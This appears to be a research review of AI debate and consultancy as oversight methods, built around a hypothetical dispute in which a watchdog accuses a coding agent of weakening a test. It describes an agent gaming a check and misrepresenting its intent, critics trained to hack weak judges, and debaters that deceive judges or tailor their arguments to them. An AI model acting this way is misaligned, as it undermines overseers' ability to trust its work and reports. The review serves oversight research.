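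They argue that letting the consultant choose its answer does not solve the problem, because accuracy then depends mostly on the consultant's honesty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of mathematics problems, so a judge who believed everything it said would score very well while providing no oversight.

One proposed measure is how much better an AI system does by defending the truth. Let p be the probability the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and q the probability the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that instead. The score is log p − log q. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. If the judge finds the system equally convincing either way, the score is zero and the system loses nothing by lying. The measure requires no assumption about how often consultants are wrong.

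Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their version of the score, a perfect result is 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and the unaided judge scored 1.24. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so the judge did much worse with a consultant than with no help.

A judge who read a single argument and asked no questions scored 1.23. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. They may be right, but the consultants also had different instructions, which told them to answer with the sole goal of convincing the judge. Khan and colleagues also found that model judges became more accurate as they asked a consultant more questions. Sudhir and colleagues' experiment was small and had only one judge, so it is weak evidence that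 questioning a consultant does harm.

Kenton and colleagues accept much of the objection, although they deliberately assigned the consultant's answer at random to imitate a worst case of training on human feedback. They say it would be strong evidence for debate if judges who saw a debate clearly outperformed unaided judges and, where there is a text, were as accurate as judges who had read it. They found neither result, but they remain hopeful because they didn't train the debaters or the judges.

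For accusations of misconduct, consultancy is a less artificial comparison than it first appears, because an accused agent will probably deny the charge whether or not it is guilty. Debate's advantage over consultancy is therefore a good reason to hear the watchdog as well as the accused agent. It does not show that hearing both is better than reading the record, and reading the record was better in the experiments that compared the two.

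### What the logs could verify

The gains from debate in these experiments depend on evidence that the judge can trust. In the dispute over the weakened test, the company's logs could provide that evidence if the agent had no way to edit them. Software could then confirm that a line is in the log, just as it confirmed quotations from the stories.

The manager could rely on such a system for the change to the limit, the exact wording of the developer's request, and the result of each test run. If the agent claimed that it had changed the limit before running anything, the recorded times would show whether that was true.

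The model judges did much better with the full text, so it would be sensible for the manager to look at these entries before hearing any arguments. But a log is harder to read than a story, and this manager doesn't read code. Somebody may have to explain the entries, and a dishonest party could use the explanation to mislead.

Verification also works differently for the agent's own statements. If its working notes include the sentence "the request seems to cover the one-cent limit", software can confirm that the agent wrote this before the edit, but not that the agent believed it.

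The two sides can also disagree about whether the developer's instruction to update the tests where needed allowed the agent to relax the limit, even though both can quote it. In the failed TruthfulQA debates that Kenton and colleagues read, half of the judge's mistakes came from ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its own answer. The agent could likewise interpret an ambiguous instruction to suit its own case.

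The manager may therefore have to judge intent from something close to a debate without quotations. Khan and colleagues' judge was least accurate in that format, and a party with the wrong answer found it easiest to lie.

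## Studies of debaters' persuasiveness

Future AI systems will probably argue better, for both true and false answers, than the students and language models in these experiments. Several groups have therefore made debaters more persuasive and measured the effect on the judge's accuracy. Accuracy rose on questions about stories, but the effect was weaker on other tasks. In one experiment, models trained to win debates also learned to exploit the judge.

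### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

Persuasiveness is how often a debater wins the judge's vote, whether or not the debater is right. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so developers could use it even on questions that no human can settle.

The simplest measure of persuasiveness is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had the two debaters swap sides and argue every question again, then averaged the results. A debater that wins more than half of these debates is the more persuasive of the pair.

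To compare many debaters at once, they used Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Each debater gets a number, and only the difference between two numbers matters. If the ratings are E₁ and E₂, the first debater's expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

For example, when each model chose the best of 16 drafts, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60. The difference is 201 points, so the power of ten is 10^(−0.50), or about 0.31, and GPT-4-Turbo should win 1/1.31, or 76%, of their debates. Two debaters with the same rating should each win half. The researchers set the rating of Claude 2.1, writing a single draft, at zero and chose the other ratings to fit the observed win rates.

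The researchers made debaters more persuasive by choosing among drafts, as they had in their main test with human judges. In this method, called best-of-N, a second model that could not read the story chose one of N drafts. It saw each draft beside a stock reply, "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong", and estimated how likely it was to vote for the draft's side.

In one published example, two drafts argue that a story's narrator does not see Gorb, an Earthman posing as an alien, as a hero. The second model gave one draft a 99.98% chance of winning its vote and the other 95%. The first draft went into the debate because the procedure picks the draft with the higher chance, without checking whether its argument is true.

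Khan and colleagues also tried having a critic suggest improvements to each draft, but best-of-N produced more persuasive debaters. For GPT-4-Turbo, the benefit of generating more drafts for best-of-N levelled off at about 16.

### Why skill helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a tournament on 291 questions about stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debaters were based on GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude, and used different numbers of drafts and critiques. Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The ratings for correct answers were higher, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

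The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge was more accurate when the debater was more persuasive. This partly repeats the earlier finding, because when two copies debate, the judge's accuracy is the win rate of the copy with the correct answer (by the Elo formula, an accuracy of 76% corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points). But the questions were new, so the trend did not depend on the ones used in the tournament. It also appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 judged the debates.

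More persuasive debaters also tended to give more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to make quotations up. So in this task, being persuasive partly means being good at finding real evidence, which would help explain why persuasiveness and accuracy rose together.

With consultants, by contrast, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. The consultant in the earlier example convinces the judge in 90% of cases when right and 40% when wrong, which gives the judge an accuracy of 75%. If choosing among drafts raised these figures to 95% and 60%, the consultant would win more often, but the judge's accuracy would fall to 67.5%.

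Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for correct answers because developers had trained them on human feedback. Extra drafts could improve the case for a wrong answer much more, since they let the consultant look for deceptive arguments. In a debate, the opponent can rebut those arguments and also gets better at arguing.

In the student debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with human debaters than with the less skilled GPT-4 debaters, but worse with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants. These differences are modest for an experiment of that size, but both are in the direction expected from the later results.

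Khan and colleagues also tested weaker models, replacing their best debater with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 in a run with 519 human verdicts on 32 questions. People were less accurate than in any of the runs with GPT-4 models. They were about equally accurate with both replacements, although the model judges had rated Claude 2.1 above GPT-3.5 by 139 points. Khan and colleagues conclude that different things persuade people and language models. A developer who used model judges to make a debater more persuasive might therefore not know how the change would affect a human manager.

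GPT-4-Turbo judged debates less accurately when a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the drafts, and the benefit of extra drafts was less clear. Some of the improvement apparently came from fitting the arguments to one particular judge model.

### Weaker results on other tasks

Kenton and colleagues looked for the same trend across their nine tasks. The debaters were the four models that had served as judges, plus a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four drafts. To save effort, the researchers used only opening arguments, in 512 pairings, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge.

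All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. On tasks with a hidden text, this advantage seemed slightly larger for more skilled debaters, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. On text tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues think this may be because judges depend more on the debaters when they cannot see the evidence. They describe the overall effect on accuracy as relatively small and warn that the stronger trend on hidden-text tasks may not extend far beyond *QuALITY*. Those tasks are still the closer comparison for accusations of AI misconduct.

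Choosing the best of four drafts made Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because this technique, called best-of-N, is supposed to approximate training with less compute. But four is a fairly small number of drafts, and Khan and colleagues used up to 32.

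### Training debaters to win

Best-of-N can only select arguments that a model was already fairly likely to write. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and shifts towards behaviour that earns a reward, can produce behaviour that the original model would almost never have shown. Training debaters this way is therefore a harder test of whether winning and telling the truth go together, and is closer to the 2018 proposal.

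The earliest evidence from training does not count clearly for or against debate. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes work at the AI company Anthropic that used single-turn debates on questions about stories. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the training did not significantly increase the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call the same results promising and say that stronger debaters helped more there than in their own experiments. Both descriptions could be correct if stronger debaters helped but training contributed little.

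Arnesen and colleagues trained models by self-play, in which a model debates against itself, and found that judges became more accurate. They present this positive result as the first of its kind. They expect better debaters to produce better verdicts, provided that the ability to refute arguments improves along with the ability to make them. That condition is plausible when both debaters can read the same story, but it may fail when only one side knows the facts.

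Debaters in both of these projects were told which answer to defend. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues (2026) let the first debater, the proposer, choose its answer. The proposer solved a competition mathematics problem, and a critic then attacked the solution. In the longer version, the proposer replied and the critic spoke again. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, acted as judge and decided whether to accept the solution. The proposer was rewarded if the judge accepted it, and the critic if the judge refused.

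The proposer's solutions became more accurate during training. With the weak judge, they improved more than when the proposer trained without a critic, but less than when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But the judge got much worse. After about 50 training steps in the longer version, it increasingly rejected correct solutions.

Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution, flawed or not, in strong, emotive language. In the longer version, it also learned to call the solution correct at first and then denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same happened more slowly with a stronger judge, which was the same model as the debaters. This is judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right.

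These results come from a single training run for each version and judge, and Wells and colleagues caution against drawing firm comparisons from them. But the cause they identify is in the rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection and always spoke last. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In their early experiments, a critic with no word limit won almost every time by writing at length.

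Training the critic may be unnecessary. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) used best-of-N on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with newer models as debaters and weaker ones as judges. Extra rounds of debate reduced judge hacking where it occurred, and improving the proposer against an unchanging critic worked about as well as improving both sides. If this holds more widely, most of the benefit comes from the proposer facing criticism, and optimizing the critic to win adds little.

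A watchdog rewarded whenever the manager upholds its accusation would be in the same position as the critic in the mathematics debates. It would get the same reward for a successful accusation against an innocent agent as against a guilty one, so training could teach it to make every accusation sound damning. Wells and colleagues suggest heavily penalising the critic if the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. This could work for a false claim about the logs, but an innocent coding agent may have no way to show that the watchdog is wrong about its intent.

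### Sincerity and the last word

In the story experiments, debaters defended their assigned answers, whether or not they believed them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of belief directly, using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common response as each model's belief. They reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145 of 300. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

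All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own views may explain it instead. In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge favoured the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' moral views, as seems likely for models with similar training, sincere arguments would have won more often even if sincerity itself made no difference.

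In a second test, GPT-5 compared arguments a model had written for and against what it believed, without knowing which were which. GPT-5 generally rated the insincere arguments as clearer and more relevant, and as offering more evidence, even though they did worse in the debates. A manager who hoped to recognise an honest agent by how well it writes could therefore be misled.

The models also adapted to what they thought the judge wanted to hear. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described a judge likely to disagree with the model, and let the model choose which side to argue. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might be told that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side such a judge would prefer, but seldom switched when they knew nothing about the judge. An accused agent might likewise choose the explanation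 that suits a particular manager.

Speaking order had a large effect. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whichever spoke second in all of the six pairings except that of the strongest and weakest models. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in accuracy between debates with simultaneous turns and debates where one side answered the other. Their questions had correct answers, so the judge could rely on something besides the arguments, which may be why the last word mattered less. The critic in the mathematics debates exploited having the last word, but only after training.

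In the dispute over the weakened test, the watchdog reports first and the agent replies, so the agent has the last word. The question of intent is also more like a moral dilemma than a mathematics problem, because the manager may have little independent way to check an answer. Wells and colleagues propose that both sides submit their final statements at the same time, which the manager could easily require.

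### Unequal skill and a reason to lie

Judges became more accurate when both debaters improved together. But a watchdog and a coding agent may differ greatly in skill, especially if the company uses a small, cheap model to review the work of an expensive one.

The tournament run by Khan and colleagues included some very unequal matches. In one, GPT-3.5 with a single draft faced Claude 2.1 with the help of a critic. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, ruled for GPT-3.5 in only 13.5% of the debates. GPT-3.5 had the correct answer in half of them, so even if it lost every debate in which it was wrong, it won at most 27% of those in which it was right. The judge was therefore less accurate than chance when the weaker side was right.

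The Elo formula gives a rough idea of how a difference in skill can cancel the advantage of telling the truth. Suppose this advantage is worth 200 points, which corresponds to about 76% accuracy when the debaters are equally skilled. A watchdog that is right but 200 points less skilled than the agent would win half of its cases, and one that is 400 points less skilled would win 24%. If the watchdog were more skilled than the agent, it would instead often persuade the manager to convict innocent agents.

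The other difference is motive, since Khan and colleagues' models tended to concede when defending a wrong answer. When the researchers gave deception tips to the debater with the wrong answer, the judge's accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. The researchers then switched to giving both sides the same instructions. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about a debater that is determined to deceive and good at it.

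Deceptive models would not necessarily reverse the trend. Choosing among drafts made arguments for wrong answers more persuasive, but judges still became more accurate because arguments for right answers improved more. In that experiment, however, the honest debater could search the same story for a better quotation. If the watchdog and the agent are equally skilled and both can read the logs, there is some reason to expect that judges would also become more accurate about whether the agent changed the test.

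Claims about intent differ because a more capable agent can give a more detailed and consistent account of how it misread the instruction, but a more capable watchdog still has no record of the agent's reasoning to quote. The watchdog's ability to refute then stops improving while the agent's ability to explain continues to grow, so the condition that Arnesen and colleagues set is not met. On intent, the agent is in much the same position as a consultant, and judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

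## Experiments with judges who already hold a view

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment began each debate with no strong view, since readers of a story about a Russian spy seldom have an opinion in advance about why he sold ammunition to two Cubans. The paper lists this as a limitation because the experiment could not test whether debate works on people who have already made up their minds. The manager in the dispute over the weakened test may already have a firm view. Having relied on the coding agent for months may make the manager slow to believe that it cheated, and having just read about an AI system attacking another company may make them believe it too quickly.

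Two later experiments recruited judges with known views, one on COVID-19 and the other on unfamiliar technology. In both, judges were more accurate after a debate than before it, but hearing from a consultant did not improve their accuracy overall. Their final accuracy was far below the 84% to 88% that judges reached in the debates about stories.

### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific journal articles. The researchers recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Judges said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, went through three rounds in which they could ask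 questions, and then answered again. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

In their summary, Rahman and colleagues report that final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges, and 4.7 points higher among sceptical ones. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and the gap is wider for mainstream judges because consultants made them less accurate. The 4.7-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.2), and a test of whether debate's advantage differed between the two groups was also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

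Sceptical judges started out almost as accurate as mainstream ones because their general outlook left many of the specific answers open. For example, one claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks, and a judge could believe in masks or doubt them and still have to work out whether that was true. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of debate against strongly held false beliefs than its design suggests.

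When judges started out right about the specific claim and a consultant argued against them, they gave up the right answer in about half of the sessions. When judges started out wrong and the consultant was right, three quarters of them changed their minds. A single adviser can evidently change many judges' minds, whether the adviser is right or wrong.

The next table shows how often judges changed their answers, depending on how confident they were at first.

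| Initial confidence | Right to wrong: debate | Right to wrong: consultancy | Wrong to right: debate | Wrong to right: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 40%) | 11.8% | 40.7% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 20.2% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (over 70%) | 13.1% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

Debate clearly helped judges who were right at the start, who were much less likely to be talked out of their answer when an opponent was there to respond (first pair of columns). Debate was not reliably better than consultancy at correcting wrong answers, since none of the differences in the last two columns was statistically significant. Only a third of judges who were confidently wrong changed their minds after a debate.

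Judges were also overconfident afterwards, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than a constant 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is much worse. In the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, by contrast, people who judged debates tended to be underconfident.

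The researchers then had GPT-4o judge in the participants' place, giving it their personal details and COVID-19 beliefs. These imitation judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o without an assigned character was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people.

Rahman and colleagues see promise here for automated judging. But after debates, the imitation judges agreed with the people they were imitating only 66.1% of the time, while GPT-4o with no character to play agreed with them slightly more often (67.9%). The imitation judges were more accurate, but they were not judging as those people had. This also limits what we can learn from the researchers' tests on climate claims, which used only model judges. Their evidence about people's own prior views comes only from COVID-19.

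### Unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a larger experiment with 507 people and a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose ten developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of one true and one false statement, and tied every pair to a broader belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will find it easier to believe that US policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market.

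About half the judges held the true general belief and half held the false one. Each person judged only one session, so an earlier debate could not affect their judgment. The debaters had an advantage because they knew more than the judge, not because they could see text hidden from the judge.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The 16-point gain overstates the benefit of debate because the debate judges happened to start below chance. Replacing their first answers with coin tosses would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points on average. With roughly 100 people in each of the five conditions, a final accuracy of 57.6% is also not clearly better than chance.

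Two other groups read debates before taking part in a discussion. One went from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither gain was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. All three groups improved, so debate probably helped, but it is uncertain by how much.

Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Keeping only judgments made with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85% brought accuracy only to 75.0% and left little more than a quarter of the judgments. In Khan and colleagues' earlier experiment, where judges read finished debates about stories, the 75% threshold had given 94% accuracy.

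There is no statistical evidence for the researchers' further suggestion that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions. Some judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another statement on the same topic, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 had been on a commercial flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, with p = 1.0 after a correction for multiple tests, which raises each p-value and caps it at 1. The plausible range for the final accuracy, 49% to 67%, includes chance.

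The argument for a carry-over is that the final figure is close to the 57.6% for judges who answered about the statement they had seen debated. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better for the judges who answered a related question, which means they could have lost much or all of the benefit of the debate. For now, there is little reason to expect that a manager who changes their mind about one accusation would judge the next one better.

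### Combining several people's verdicts

The highest score for human judges in this experiment is 65.3%, up from 45.8%, for group votes that gave confident members more weight (p = 0.028). The score for ordinary majority votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The researchers got both results by combining judgments they had already collected and scoring each group's decision, so 65.3% is not directly comparable with the 57.6% for individual judges.

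In the sessions where people met, discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Adding two language models to the discussion didn't significantly help either. If a company wanted several managers to rule on the watchdog's charge, these results slightly favour having them vote separately. Weighting the votes by confidence is riskier, because it helps only where confident people are more often right. These judges were more often right when confident, but in the COVID-19 experiment people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy even after debate.

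### Models with assigned beliefs

In the same research, debate had mixed effects on model judges. Without an assigned belief, most of them started with high accuracy, probably because their training data included the facts. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite statistically significant, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

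The researchers then instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief. Given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before debates and 8.1% after, so hearing both sides seems to have strengthened that belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judges to answer from their assigned point of view but revise it if they met strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may just have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

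The researchers' explanation is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. This fits the larger gains in the hidden-passage task.

They also had panels of three or seven model judges read a debate and then discuss it. When every panel member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, the members tended to side with the majority, and judges in the minority were more likely to switch if they were right than if they were wrong. In panels of three, minority judges with the correct answer abandoned it in 25.8% of cases, while those with the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

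In the three-member panels where judges reported their confidence, minority judges who were right had been slightly more confident than those who were wrong, so a lack of confidence doesn't explain why the judges who were right gave way more often. The difference in how often the two groups gave way was not statistically significant once the analysis took confidence into account. Requiring a unanimous decision lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

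Panels made up of different models with different personal backgrounds showed the reverse pattern. In the seven-member panels, 11.1% of judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's view, compared with 27.8% of those in a mistaken minority, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the models and backgrounds were changed together, the results don't show which made the difference. The judges were all models with beliefs written into their instructions, and a panel of people might behave differently. Still, a company that asked seven copies of one model to decide between the watchdog and the coding agent should not treat their agreement as seven independent opinions.

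### Trusting the system under review

In both experiments where the judges' views were known, those views were about the subject of the debate. A manager may also have an opinion about the AI system itself. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied the most common such opinion, that the system is usually right.

Each of 106 British freelancers received 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

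The lists did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those who did not were right 74% of the time. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting every one without any research would have worked at least as well.

More worryingly, the research raised people's confidence in GPT-4's incorrect answers as well as its correct ones, though by less. Researching a false answer should, on average, make someone who weighs evidence well less confident in it. Participants' written explanations suggest that this didn't happen because many took finding no contradiction as evidence for GPT-4's answer, although they often lacked the knowledge to recognise one. Where GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, experts who reviewed the lists thought that only 39% of the suggested questions would have led a layperson towards the right answer.

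A preliminary experiment did include a simple form of debate, in which 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5 and half of them also read one argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Reading both sides may have helped a little, but it didn't make people more accurate than the model they were supposed to be checking.

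Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a chat model did better on factual questions than either people or the model alone. Participants were less accurate on questions where they had exchanged more messages with the model. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered what they knew and accepted the model's answers for the rest, though harder questions may also just take more discussion. Relying on the model in this way works well if it makes only occasional honest mistakes, but would fail if it lies about what it has done.

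None of these tests involved debaters who could answer each other over several turns, and Recchia and colleagues say their results do not show whether such protocols work. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Recchia, Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines debate directly. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who simply consulted a leading model that had chosen its own answer.

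### Judges who cannot read code

A research group at New York University came close to testing the manager's position. They asked people with no programming experience to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, after hearing from two debaters or one consultant. The judges could also search the web. The researchers ran two pilots with five judges and 20 sessions each, using GPT-4-Turbo on easy problems and Claude 3 Opus on harder ones.

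The researchers gave up because the models were not good enough at defending wrong answers. On an easy problem, one consultant had to defend the claim that the text "Hello world" contained a sentence beginning with the word "I", and argued that it did so in an abstract sense. On the harder problems, debaters on both sides made too many mistakes. Claude 3 Opus also refused to help when its instructions hinted at deception. Giving the dishonest side a falsified record of the program's steps had little effect.

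Judges recognized the dishonest consultants so often that the pilots could not test what happens when an expert can fool a layperson. The researchers did not regard this as evidence against debate, and a repeat with newer models might well succeed. One judge believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. The consultant's answer was correct, but a coding agent with a false story about the weakened test could be just as consistent.

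### The manager's starting view

A manager who hears the watchdog's charge will probably already have a view of the company that built the coding agent, of the watchdog's record, or of AI in general. Recchia and colleagues raise a similar worry about people deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human aims. Such people may be inclined to believe the model because it is so often right about other things, and because their employer wants the claim to be true. A general distrust of AI doesn't protect against error, since the watchdog is an AI system too. Some starting views are justified, however. If the watchdog has raised many false alarms, the manager has good reason to doubt the next one.

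The COVID-19 results suggest that hearing both sides would help most if the manager's first impression was correct. Suppose the manager rightly suspects the agent and questions only the agent. In the comparable sessions, where a consultant argued against a correct answer, judges gave up that answer about half the time. Far fewer did so when an opponent was present. Hearing both sides would probably help less if the manager was confident and mistaken, because two thirds of the judges in that position were still wrong after a debate.

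Final accuracy of about 58% to 70% is low for a procedure that might decide whether a company keeps using an AI system. Judges' prior views can't explain the whole gap between these results and those of the story experiments. The debates about COVID-19 and technology also had no verified quotations from a hidden text, and their questions were of a different kind. With all these differences present at once, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the judges' prior views.

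The story experiments are still the better guide to the claim that the agent changed the test's limit, since few managers will have strong feelings about a line of code. The claim about intent is more like the claims in the harder experiments, but unlike the COVID-19 debaters, the two sides have no published evidence to cite. If the watchdog has no new fact about what the agent meant, the manager is likely to end the debate believing what they believed at the start.

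## Experiments in which one model challenges another's work

In the dispute over the weakened test, the watchdog reads the coding agent's work and reports a fault, rather than defending an assigned answer. Several experiments published in 2026 are similar in that one model produces an answer, a critic says whether it is faulty, and a weaker model acts as judge. In one set of experiments, the critic gained nothing by finding fault and tended to be too lenient. In another, it was rewarded whenever the judge rejected an answer, and it learned to object to correct ones.

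### Critics that are free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic read a proposed solution and decided whether to agree with it. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then ruled on whether the solution was correct. The judge had the same information as the other models, so the critic could help only by being better than the judge at checking the solution.

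The researchers compared this with open consultancy, where the model that wrote the solution argued for it unopposed. They also had the judge rule on the solution without any arguments, which is close to the unaided baseline.

The experiments used 976 programming problems, where a correct solution had to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from example grids and must produce the final grid exactly. The model that wrote and criticised solutions came from the same family as the judge but was always better at the task, sometimes by a wide margin. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June 2026, added competition mathematics.

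The judges' score was macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for acceptances and another for rejections. The F1 score for acceptances is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's acceptances that were right and R is the share of correct solutions that it accepted. The score for rejections applies the same formula to rejections and incorrect solutions. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepted every solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be correct about 61% of the time but would score only 0.38, because it would never reject an incorrect one.

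The table shows the scores. Each row names the model that wrote and criticised solutions, followed by the judge.

| Task | Models | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
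| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate over consultancy: both pairings on logic, the larger Qwen models on code and mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. The gains in plain accuracy for those five ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

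Debate has a smaller advantage over showing the judge only the solution than over consultancy. On mathematics, consultancy made all three judges worse than they were with no arguments, so part of debate's advantage over consultancy there is that it avoided this harm. With gpt-oss, debate scored about the same as the solution alone.

The mathematics results should be read with some caution. The researchers had left this kind of problem out of their paper because a solution could reach the right number through an unjustified step. In one pilot debate, the critic accepted such a step and went on to check the arithmetic.

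### What the critic and the judge need

On code and logic, debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. With gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen models on code, the critic was about as good at this as a judge who read only the solution, so it had little to add. Every model in the experiment was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

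A change of judge supports this explanation. Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge in the finished programming debates between the larger Qwen models with the 122B model that had written the arguments. The score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score after debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, because the better judge could find most of the faults by itself. When the original judge was given simpler instructions, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 0.14 to about 0.07. The researchers treat the smaller figure as the more reliable estimate.

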